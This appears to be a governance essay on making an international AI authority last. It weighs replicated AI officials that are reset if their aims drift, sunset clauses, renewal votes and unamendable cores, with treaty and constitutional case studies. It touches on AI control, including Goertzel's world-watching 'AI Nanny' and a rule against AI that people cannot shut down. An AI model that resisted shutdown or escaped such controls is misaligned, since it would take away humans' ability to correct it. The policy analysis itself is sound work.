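Keeping copies of this system in many places would protect it against accidents. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and the authority compares the copies every year and restores any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion, and the record would have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. This works only if the copies fail independently, so a design flaw or an attack that affected all eleven at once would defeat it.

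AI systems could also do the authority's daily work, and they would have no reason to seek jobs at the companies they inspected. If experience began to change a system's aims, the authority could restart it from the stored original. On this view, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could interrupt such an institution.

The proposal works only if developers can build AI that reliably pursues the aims people give it. Otherwise, the copies would preserve the wrong aims. The authority would also have to entrust its mandate to the kind of technology it was created to restrain.

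Restarting a system is simple only if its aims are separate from the rest of what it has learned. Otherwise, each restart would erase useful knowledge along with unwanted changes, and an authority that repeatedly lost its knowledge of new AI systems would offer little protection. Human supervisors could decide which changes to keep, but they would bring back the ordinary human causes of drift.

Even if all of this worked, machine officials would enforce a founding mistake, such as Carolina's clause on slavery, as faithfully as a good rule. Although drift can destroy a good mandate, it is also one way people escape a bad one.

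This leaves defenders of permanence with a dilemma, because human institutions may drift from their mandates too soon to provide lasting safety, while machines that stayed true to a mandate for long enough would preserve any founding error just as long. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the founders include a terrible mistake. A machine-run authority that never drifted would have an 80 per cent chance of still serving a good mandate after a thousand years, compared with about 29 per cent (0.8 × 0.366) for a human-run authority with a 1 per cent chance of drift each decade. These figures leave out what happens in the other cases, where people might repair or replace a human institution that had gone wrong, but the machines would defend the founders' mistake.

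A defender could answer that the founders should make a decision procedure permanent but let its conclusions change as people learn more. That would help correct many moral and scientific errors, but the founders could also get the procedure wrong, for example by giving votes to the wrong people or excluding digital minds.

AI could also help counter drift without enforcing anything. A system could compare the authority's conduct with the founders' records and publish a yearly account of the departures, and people could decide whether each one was a failure or an improvement. Everyone could then see changes too slow for any single generation of officials to notice. If the authority could be removed, outsiders could also act on what they read.

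## Sunset clauses and periodic renewal

A yearly account of how far an authority has drifted is of little use if nobody ever has to act on it. A sunset clause forces a decision by ending a law or an institution on a set date unless the people entitled to renew it do so. Supporters of the institution then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally they only have to block any vote to close it.

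An AI authority with a sunset clause would not be permanent, even if its members kept renewing it for a thousand years, because it would expire unless they acted to renew it.

People often confuse sunset clauses with other treaty provisions about time. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts.

| Provision | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The institution closes | The US independent counsel law, which Congress let lapse in 1999 |
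| Fixed term | The institution closes, and only a new agreement can continue its work | The European Coal and Steel Community |
| Review conference | The institution carries on unchanged | The conference that Article 109 of the UN Charter allows |
| Withdrawal right | The institution carries on with all its members | The three-month notice clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

### Jefferson's nineteen years

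The classic argument for laws that expire comes from *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789. In it, Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", where usufruct means the legal right to use property without owning it. He argued that a man's heirs have to pay his debts only because the law of their society says so. But no society has authority over two whole generations, so in Jefferson's view they are like two independent nations, and neither can make law for the other.

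He then calculated how long a generation lasts. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year. It would have 348,417 members over the age of 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after that time. (If everyone lived to 83, the same method would give about 31 years.)

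Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, because factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to get past checks. His answer applies even more strongly to an authority that outsiders could not remove.

Madison was sceptical in his reply of February 1790, collected in *Jefferson* (1999). He worried that a government that had to be renewed by a fixed date might lapse by accident and leave the country without one. He also pointed out that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit the people who inherit them.

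Both objections apply to AI. An accidental gap could be fatal if the danger were severe enough, and later generations would benefit from an authority that kept humanity alive. Jefferson's principle also gives a reason not to let the authority lapse, since someone with a usufruct has to hand the property on intact. A generation that let the authority lapse and caused a catastrophe would have broken that duty.

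### What expiry changes

Madison also warned that if all ordinary laws expired automatically, the property rights that depended on them would lapse too. But in the first Congress he won a sunset clause for a law on import duties, as Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*. Some members thought the clause was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without it the president or a single house could block the repeal.

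Alexander Hamilton used a similar argument to defend the rule in the US Constitution that Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Legislators would have to debate regularly whether the country needed an army, and the opposition would have a chance to warn the public. Hamilton thought people plotting against the public interest would find it harder to hold a coalition together through many votes than to win a single vote. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, partly because legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one.

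Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators can learn between votes. If their first decision is likely to be wrong, a second decision some years later will probably be better. People also tend to overreact to new and vivid dangers, and an expiry date makes legislators reconsider the law after the alarm has had time to fade. But if the first decision is probably right, a sunset clause creates extra work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good policy.

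AI policy is very uncertain, so this reasoning favours a sunset clause. States might well create an AI authority just after a frightening disaster, when they are most likely to give it too much power. After fifty quiet years, however, voters might underestimate the danger because they had never seen it. A sunset clause therefore makes it easier to remove excessive powers, but also makes it easier for the authority to lapse while it is still needed.

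Expiry also reduces the reward for lobbying for a favourable rule. Suppose such a rule is worth *v* a year to a company, which values each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. A permanent rule is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and one that lasts *n* years is worth *v*(1 − *δ*ⁿ)/(1 − *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, a five-year rule is worth 41 per cent as much as a permanent one, so the company should be willing to spend less to get it.

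If the authority's mandate has to be renewed every five years, interest groups may have to spend money on lobbying each time. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that temporary laws increase the total amount that legislators can extract from interest groups and make planning harder for governments and businesses. Kysar also doubts that lawmakers learn much from sunsets, since they can't tell in advance how long a law should last.

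After the first American state passed a general sunset law in 1976, about half of the states adopted similar laws, which closed agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that the laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt concludes that sunsets bring benefits only if legislators seriously review the agency and it will really close unless they vote to renew it; otherwise the dates become symbolic.

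### Time limits in treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is probably the closest precedent for a renewable limit on a dangerous technology. The American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Italy, West Germany and some other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to give up the bomb forever while five states kept theirs, so the negotiators agreed on an initial term of 25 years. A majority of members would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members could not vote to end the treaty immediately, so this was weaker than a true sunset clause, though a single short extension would have had much the same effect.

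The members met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, while many developing countries preferred fixed periods that would keep up the pressure for disarmament. Supporters of an indefinite extension had enough votes to win, but they made a bargain to avoid a split that would weaken the treaty. Members would hold stronger reviews every five years and adopt a list of disarmament goals, including the completion by 1996 of a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had demanded because of Israel's arsenal. In return, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

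States finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Once the NPT became permanent, the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire. They could still refuse to agree at the five-yearly reviews, and the 2015 review failed largely because of the dispute over the Middle East, but the treaty stayed in force. The renewal deadline had given them real bargaining power, which they exchanged mostly for promises. However, the treaty has also survived several bitter quarrels that might have ended it if members had needed to renew it.

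The Coal and Steel Community closed on schedule and without incident in July 2002, because the European Commission had been doing its work since 1967 and ordinary European law applied to coal and steel afterwards. The six founders had created their wider economic community in 1957 with no end date. An AI authority could expire just as safely if its successor were already working.

A promised review conference may achieve little if the treaty stays in force without it, as the UN Charter shows. Some smaller countries disliked the great powers' veto in 1945, and Article 109 offered them the prospect of a conference to review the Charter. If none had met within ten years, the General Assembly had to put the question of holding one on its agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date, but the committee never did. The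 Charter stayed in force anyway, so the states that benefited from it had no reason to hurry. Even if the conference had met, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked changes by refusing to ratify them.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set different expiry dates for different limits. For example, a cap on working centrifuges was due to last ten years, and a ban on enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent fifteen. Critics said that Iran could wait for the limits to expire. President Trump called the sunset provisions unacceptable when he took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. The deal broke down before most of its expiry dates arrived, so it can't show whether Iran would have waited and then built a bomb.

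The deal also got around the Security Council veto by reversing the default. If one of the parties reported a serious breach, UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to protect Iran. This power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it in late August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China disputed that this was lawful, and Iran declared on 18 October that the deal's restrictions were over. Negotiators can choose a different default for each power they create, but an expiry date puts pressure on the holders of a power to use it before they lose it.

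### Why so many agreements have an end date

End dates are common in international agreements. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, more than half of which have a finite term. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds from 1970 to 1999. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports finite terms in just over half of environmental agreements and above 80 per cent of economic ones.

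Her explanation is that states often cannot predict how much they will gain or lose from an agreement over time, and a finite term protects them from being stuck with a bad deal. About 60 per cent of the agreements in the sample involve a high degree of this uncertainty, and she finds that these are more likely to have an end date. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* offers another explanation, that the choice of duration depends heavily on the laws and institutions that already exist when states negotiate. Both explanations could be right.

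The 1962 coffee agreement is one of Koremenos' main examples. It gave each exporting country a quota to keep prices up. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept quotas that lasted a few years, and they renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos argues that this series of short agreements was a deeper commitment than many permanent human rights treaties, which are so vague that they require little of the states that sign them.

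She is too generous in treating the end of the coffee quotas as a success on the grounds that the problems that had justified them were solved. In July 1989 the members suspended the quotas because they could not agree on new ones, and the price of coffee fell by about half within months. Poor farmers suffered badly, but the world recovered. A similar quarrel over renewing an AI authority could do permanent damage.

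Finite terms may also help states reach an agreement. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. States bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. If dangerous AI were only a few years away, a ten-year authority that states could create in time would be better than a permanent one still under negotiation.

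### How long AI proposals would last

Proposals for controlling AI differ widely in how long the control would last and who could end it. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), has the longest fixed term. It describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the whole world, control large numbers of robots and prevent dangerous inventions. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity, the point when machine intelligence would improve so fast that nobody could predict the results. The machine would be built with the goal of handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

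This time limit has no renewal vote. If people learned to build safe superintelligence after 20 years, Goertzel accepts that they might have to wait another 180. If the problem remained unsolved after 200 years, they could launch the machine again. His only answer to the possibility that somebody finds a fatal flaw soon after the launch is "Oops." For everybody alive at the launch, the machine would be effectively permanent. His 2012 paper on the same idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

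*A Narrow Path*, a plan from Miotti's group ControlAI, has a much shorter first stage. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes it as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give researchers time to make AI safe. Later stages would bring international coordination and then safe, transformative AI. Twenty years is easier to defend than 200, because many of the people who agreed to the moratorium would still be alive to judge the results. But safety research may take more or less time than planned, so states would need a way to extend the moratorium or end it early.

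*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance team, has no end date. A state can leave with twelve months' notice, but the draft is designed so that leaving would not help it build superintelligence quickly. For example, the treaty's executive council could limit AI chip production, partly so that a state that left would need longer to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary, if other methods failed, states could also carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, so a state could leave the treaty without escaping its main prohibition.

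Critics have complained that this treaty has no exit plan. A commenter in the forum thread *New report* replies that its governing body could relax the rules once developers had good evidence that their systems were safe. That is reasonable if the body is willing to relax them, but a sunset clause is meant for cases where it is unwilling.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, deals most directly with how such an agreement would end. He found that none of the earlier treaties he examined, on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, states the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a member's withdrawal. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. States would then raise the limit on training computation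 in stages.

He would also let states withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. MIRI's twelve months' notice would help the remaining states more, because they would have longer to react to a withdrawal.

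Even a treaty with no end date is not strictly permanent, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties its members can end it at any time if they all agree. But if the treaty says nothing about leaving, a single member generally has no right to leave unless the members intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

### Hold-up, preparation and routine

A renewal vote lets every state whose consent is needed demand something in return. In the earlier payoff table, two rivals each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. Suppose the authority closes unless both agree to renew it. Either could threaten to refuse unless the other made a concession, and the other would be better off making any concession worth less than 1 point than letting the race begin. The threat is risky, because the state making it would also lose a point if the authority closed.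 But each might expect the other to give way, as the coffee producers may have expected of each other in 1989.

Such demands are not always selfish. States without nuclear weapons used the 1995 deadline to demand disarmament, which the nuclear powers had promised and not delivered. A poor country might use a renewal vote to ask for a fair share of the benefits of AI. But it is hard to write rules that allow these demands and exclude blackmail.

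An end date also lets developers prepare for the limits to end. Finke points out that a company confident they would lapse could spend the last years doing this, perhaps by collecting data and planning large training runs, without breaking any rule. Companies would also know when to lobby. The authority might have to tighten its limits as the date approached, and tighter limits would be harder to enforce.

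Outright cheating can unravel an agreement with a known final year, but it is less of a worry if renewal is likely. Suppose a state values next year's points at nine-tenths of this year's, and a renewed agreement would have no end date. Cheating in the final year would gain the state 1 point but put at risk a future worth 9 points, so it would still comply if it thought the chance of renewal was above one in nine.

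Renewal can also become a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. American law ends such an emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Carter has done so each year. Presidents have little reason to give up their own powers. Renewing army funding under the two-year limit has also become routine, and Congress rarely debates whether the United States should have an army.

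Routine renewal is sometimes a good sign. The US Army has lasted more than two centuries under Hamilton's rule because most Americans have always wanted an army, and Congress can still cut its funding if it becomes dangerous. A renewable AI authority might similarly last if people continued to see the need for it. But an outsider may be unable to tell whether members are renewing it because it works or because nobody has checked whether it does.

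### Who votes, and what happens if they cannot agree

The officials who run the authority should not decide whether it continues, for the reason the Iran emergency illustrates. The member states could vote on renewal instead, but if all the great powers had to agree, any one of them could close the authority by refusing. An authority meant to prevent a race between these powers most needs to deny them that option.

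An authority's chance of being renewed depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five leading powers each independently have a 95 per cent chance of supporting renewal. If all five must agree, the authority has a 77 per cent chance of surviving the vote. If four are enough, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. With an even lower threshold, a sunset clause could make an authority harder to close than one without such a clause. If a third of the members could renew it, for instance, more than two-thirds would have to oppose renewal to close it.

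If four powers could overrule the fifth, the fifth might leave or refuse to let inspectors in. In 1995 the supporters of the NPT had a majority but still looked for an agreement that everyone could accept, which was probably wise. Finke suggests that a council of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but warns that states may disagree with the council about which risks matter most and see its decisions as a threat to their sovereignty. An expert report before each vote would give states the evidence and leave the decision with them.

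The charter also has to specify what happens if members cannot agree. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) models how legislators renew temporary laws. It finds that renewal depends on whether the legislators whose votes are needed would accept the permanent policy that would return if the law lapsed. If an AI authority's lapse would lead to an immediate race, most states would dislike that outcome, but a state that expected to win might not.

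Founders could make the alternative to renewal less attractive to a likely winner. After a failed vote, inspections might continue for five years while the limits rise in steps, so that everyone could see what everyone else was building. Founders could instead extend the old rules briefly while members keep talking. Congress did this in late 2005 when it could not agree on the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. It extended the expiring provisions for about three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. But if members can repeat such extensions without limit, the sunset clause loses its force.

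The last choice is how often to hold renewal votes. Suppose each vote has a 2 per cent chance of failing. With a vote every five years, the authority would face twenty votes a century and have a 33 per cent chance of lapsing at least once. With a vote every 25 years, the chance would be 8 per cent, but people might have to live with a serious mistake for that long.

Twenty-five years is also a very long time in AI. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls to a third of its previous level each year, an unchanged limit would be nine times too high after two years and 243 times too high after five. But the authority could revise its technical limits every few months, even if states renewed its mandate every ten years.

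States could also hold the renewal vote well before the mandate ran out. If a vote in the seventh year failed, they would have three years to settle their dispute or build a replacement while the inspectors were still at work.

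## Making only a core of rules unamendable

Under a sunset clause, an authority's rules could all lapse on the same day. States could instead make a few rules unamendable and leave the rest of the charter open to ordinary amendment. If they chose the core well, people could still correct most founding errors, but nobody could vote away the most important protections. Many countries have tried this in their constitutions, with mixed results.

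### Degrees of entrenchment

An unamendable clause is the extreme case of entrenchment. Milder forms are much more common.

| Degree | What it takes to change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary vote | Any law in the United Kingdom |
| Supermajority | Two-thirds of both chambers | Most of the German constitution |
| Delay | Two votes with an election in between | Sweden's fundamental laws |
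| Consent of those affected | Agreement from whoever would lose | A US state's equal vote in the Senate |
| Temporary lock | Waiting until a set period is over | Greece, for five years after each revision |
| Unamendable | No lawful amendment is possible | The republican form of government in France |

The last row raises the question of why the people of 2050 should have less power over a constitution than the people of 1950 who wrote it. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, answers that amending a constitution and making one are different powers. The people make the constitution and delegate a limited power of amendment to parliament, which cannot use that power to destroy the constitution. The people can still make a new one. By this reasoning, an unamendable core would bind the delegates who voted under an AI authority's charter, but the member states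 could still meet and write a new charter, so the core would be much weaker than a body that nobody can remove.

International law has a similar core of rules, called peremptory norms, which include the bans on genocide and slavery. A treaty that conflicts with one is void, however many states sign it. But a later peremptory norm can modify an earlier one.

### Germany's eternity clause

The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949. It prohibits any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law.

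The drafters had the Enabling Act of March 1933 in mind. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and because two-thirds of the deputies present had voted for it, he could claim to be acting legally. Thomas Dehler, who became West Germany's first justice minister, wanted to prevent another dictator from hiding behind a "mask of legality", though he did not expect a clause to stop one.

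The clause leaves much open to change. It protects Articles 1 and 20 but not the articles between them, so parliament can restrict particular rights as long as it respects the principles behind them. Politicians can redraw or merge the Länder, as they did with three in the south-west in 1952. Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself either, though most German lawyers think parliament could not simply delete it. Under Article 146, the whole Basic Law ends when a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

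Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never used the clause to strike down an amendment. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the security services tap people's telephones without ever telling them and without court review. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that allowed the police to bug homes, but struck down much of the law that put it into practice.

The clause has had more effect on Germany's relations with other countries. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court claimed the power to check whether the European Union respected Germany's constitutional identity, meaning the core that Article 79(3) protects. Bieber (2009) explains in *An Association of Sovereign States* that the court extended the limits on European integration but found that the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the EU more powers, did not breach them. The court also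 stressed that member states remained sovereign and free to leave.

That reasoning could be a serious obstacle to a permanent AI authority. If Germany could never leave, the court might well rule that parliament had no power to join. Other countries with unamendable clauses about independence or sovereignty, such as Romania, could face the same problem. These countries might have to set aside their own unamendable rules before a global core could take effect.

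### India's judges and Honduras's term limit

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but the Supreme Court created an unamendable core in 1973. In a case about land reform, it ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any article but could not damage the constitution's "basic structure". The judges in the majority gave different lists of what this included, though most mentioned democracy, secularism and the separation of powers in some form.

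In 1975 Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down that part of the amendment, though it upheld her election. In 1976, during a state of emergency, parliament declared that its power to amend had no limit. The court struck that down too, in 1980.

Critics call the doctrine undemocratic because it restricts an elected parliament, as *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018) notes. In October 2015, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that Parliament had passed almost unanimously. The amendment gave politicians and other outsiders a say in choosing senior judges, a task that judges had largely controlled since the 1990s. The Court ruled by four votes to one that judicial independence belonged to the basic structure. The judges may have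 been right about the danger to that independence, but they were also defending their own power.

Six months earlier, judges in Honduras had done the opposite and set aside a rule that their constitution declared unamendable. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term, barred any amendment to that limit, and removed from office anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on writing a new constitution, and his opponents accused him of wanting to stay in power. In December 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed and replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015, when Hernández was president, the chamber ruled that the ban on re-election violated human rights and could not be applied. Hernández stood again and won a disputed election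 in 2017.

Who the judges were and who had appointed them mattered more than how the core was worded. Judges in India enforced an unwritten core, while judges in Honduras set aside one that was very clearly worded.

### How common the clauses are, and how long constitutions last

Unamendable clauses have become much more common. Roznai found them in 17 per cent of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. Much of the recent growth came from countries leaving communism. France's former African colonies also added to the growth by copying its ban on abolishing the republic. The clauses' popularity among drafters is not evidence that they work.

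Constitutions that contain unamendable rules often do not last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions survive for more than nineteen years. If that rate stayed constant, about one in 38 would last a hundred years. An abstract of their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789.

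Wars and other crises make constitutions more likely to fail, and Elkins and colleagues see ambitious heads of government as one of the main threats. They also find that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in writing them, if they are detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. People who can fix one bad rule have less reason to throw out the whole document. Peaceful countries may find it easier to write and keep flexible constitutions, so this finding does not prove that flexibility makes constitutions last. But it suggests that an AI authority with a large unamendable core would be more fragile than one with a small core.

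France's 1791 constitution is an early example. Its makers meant it to stay unamended for ten years, Roznai writes, but the monarchy it was built around fell within a year.

### Whether people obey the clauses

Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* provides the best evidence on enforcement. He studied 114 decisions by Europe's highest courts between 1945 and 2016. In 28, judges invalidated an amendment by citing an entrenchment clause, a term Hein also uses for clauses that only make amendment harder. He judges that only about a third of those 28 rulings helped protect democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Most of the others, in his view, wrongly restricted what voters and parliaments could decide. He concludes that the clauses are not an effective defence of democracy.

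Hein's verdict depends on his own view of which rulings were justified. Court cases also don't include any amendment that politicians never proposed because they knew it would fail. Nobody can count those amendments, but deterring them may be the clause's main effect in a country like Germany. Still, Germany has been a stable democracy for decades and might well have kept its core principles without the clause.

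Politicians who do want to get rid of an unamendable rule have several ways to do it:

- **They can replace the constitution.** Albania's 1925 constitution banned the return of the monarchy. Three years later its president, Ahmet Zogu, made himself king and introduced a new constitution, which kept the unamendable clause but used it to protect the monarchy.
- **They can amend the protecting clause first.** In 1976, after a left-wing revolution, Portugal made 15 principles unamendable, including collective ownership of the main means of production. This became awkward after the country joined the European Community. In 1989 parliament rewrote the list by ordinary amendment and dropped collectivisation.
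- **They can persuade or appoint judges to reinterpret the rule,** as happened in Honduras. Officials can do this gradually as well, in the same way that mandates drift.

It was probably good that Portugal got around its unamendable rules, because the drafters had tried to make one party's economic programme permanent. But a government that wanted to abolish elections could have used the same loophole.

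Hungary shows that an unamendable clause might achieve little against a determined majority. After Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it amended the constitution repeatedly, replaced it and enlarged the Constitutional Court. Some people hoped the court would declare amendments unconstitutional, but they were disappointed, according to *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024). *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?* (Halmai 2019) examines whether an explicit clause could have helped. Such a clause might have given the judges a firmer basis for resisting, but the party would still have had enough votes to choose new judges.

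Even a broken clause can be useful as a warning, which is roughly what Dehler had in mind. Niger's 1999 constitution had an unamendable two-term limit. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja wanted to stay on, so he dissolved parliament and then the constitutional court, which had ruled against him, and held a referendum on a new constitution. The breach was obvious to everyone. The regional organisation ECOWAS suspended Niger that October, and soldiers overthrew him four months later. Such a warning works only if somebody outside can respond, and nobody could respond effectively to a world authority strong enough to resist every state.

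### The lock-in paradox

The main reason to make any rules unamendable, despite this record and the risk of founding errors, is MacAskill's "lock-in paradox". People may have to lock in some institutions to stop somebody from locking in everything else. If every rule can be changed, a group that gains power for a few years can change the rules so that it never loses power.

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". This supports permanently protecting the means of changing one's mind, such as free debate and fair elections, rather than conclusions about how to live. Such protection isn't neutral, though, because openness is itself a value, as Stein observes in his review *What We Owe the Future, William MacAskill*. A devout society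 might reasonably object to a world constitution that required it to keep reconsidering its faith.

There is also an argument for fixing some rules soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI starts to transform the world. While nobody knows who will win, everyone has a reason to protect the losers, since they might be among them. A country already far ahead would have much less reason to sign.

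In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its values, or competition might gradually favour whichever values spread best. A core of rules could address the first by denying anyone permanent control, but it could do little about the second unless the authority also regulated competition, which would require a far larger core.

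The value of a core of unamendable rules depends on how much it reduces the risk that some group seizes power permanently. Suppose that risk is 2 per cent in each 25-year generation. The world would then have a 45 per cent chance of avoiding such a seizure for a thousand years. A core that halved the 2 per cent risk would raise that chance to 67 per cent, so it would be worth having unless the chance that it contained a ruinous mistake was more than one in three. If it cut the risk by only a tenth, which may be closer to what Hein's results suggest, it would not be worth having if the chance of a ruinous mistake was more than about 8 per cent.

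### An illustrative core for an AI authority

The following core is invented to show the difficulties, and nobody has proposed it:

1. Nobody, including the authority, may build or run an AI system that people cannot shut down.
2. The authority may act only to enforce rule 1. It may not raise an army, levy taxes or restrict criticism of its work, and no official may serve for more than eight years.
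3. Member states may change any rule outside this core by a two-thirds vote. They may close the authority by a three-quarters vote that they repeat five years later. Nobody may punish anyone for proposing a change.

The word "cannot" in Rule 1 is vague. If an AI system ran the world's payments, engineers could switch it off in a minute, but no government would dare to let them, so people could argue about whether the rule covered it. A limit on training computation would be easier to check, but like other precise wording it would go out of date, becoming too loose as algorithms improved.

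The rule could also become wrong. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, shutting one down might be like killing a person. Or the founders might have guarded against the wrong danger. Suppose the real threat was a model that helped terrorists design diseases, but that its users could shut down at any time. Rule 2 would forbid the authority to stop people from using it. Honest officials would be tempted to stretch the meaning of "cannot shut down" to cover the model, and the rule would then do little to limit their powers.

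Rule 2 may also conflict with rule 1, because stopping an illegal project inside a country with nuclear weapons could require force that the authority is not allowed to have. The ban on an army would also go out of date, since the authority could obey it while building cyberweapons that could black out a city. The eight-year limit is the clearest part of the core, but Honduras's term limit was just as clear, and the country's Supreme Court still set it aside.

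Rule 3 is the easiest to defend because it lets people correct other mistakes. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* favours judging an entrenched rule by its content, and a rule that protects people's ability to change the others burdens later generations less than most. But rule 3 still fixes who votes. A large country could split into ten states to gain votes, and in three hundred years states may no longer be the bodies that matter. Rule 3 also undermines rule 1, since closing the authority would leave the ban in place with nobody to enforce it.

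Judges usually resolve conflicts between principles by weighing them against each other. But the Federal Constitutional Court has held that the principle of democracy is "not amenable to weighing with other legal interests", and founders who call a rule unamendable will probably want it to be absolute in the same way. When three absolute rules conflict, they cannot all be followed. The founders could rank them, but putting the ban first would let officials set aside the limits on their powers in any emergency, while putting the limits first would let some dangerous projects go ahead.

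### Who interprets the core

Whoever decides what "cannot shut down" means will hold much of the power that the core was supposed to limit. If legislators dislike how a court interprets an ordinary rule, they can rewrite the rule. Making the rule unamendable takes that power away from them, so the court's interpretation stands until the judges change their minds or somebody replaces them.

Interpreters can use that power against the public as well as against officials. In 2008, 411 of Turkey's 550 deputies voted for constitutional amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at university. The constitution allowed the Constitutional Court to check only whether parliament had followed the right procedure, but the court annulled the amendments, ruling that they violated the unamendable principle of secularism. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* also cites a count of 27 political parties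 that Turkey banned between 1961 and 2019. Most were Kurdish parties accused of threatening the country's unity or Islamist parties accused of threatening secularism, and the constitution made both principles unamendable.

If the AI authority interpreted its own core, the limits in rule 2 would barely constrain it. A separate court would be better, especially if its judges served long, non-renewable terms and no single bloc could appoint them. Germany's constitutional judges serve for twelve years and cannot be reappointed, and in December 2024 parliament wrote these rules into the Basic Law so that a simple majority could no longer change them. Even so, a court with no police would depend on the authority to obey its rulings.

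Two courts could be safer than one, depending on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the authority has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each court over a century, and the two risks are independent. If it needed both courts to approve any new power, the chance that it controlled both would be only 1 per cent. But if both courts had to agree to stop an abuse, the authority would need to capture only one, and the chance of its capturing at least one is 19 per cent. The founders should therefore make refusal the default for new powers. In practice the risks would not be independent, because the same governments would probably appoint both sets of judges.

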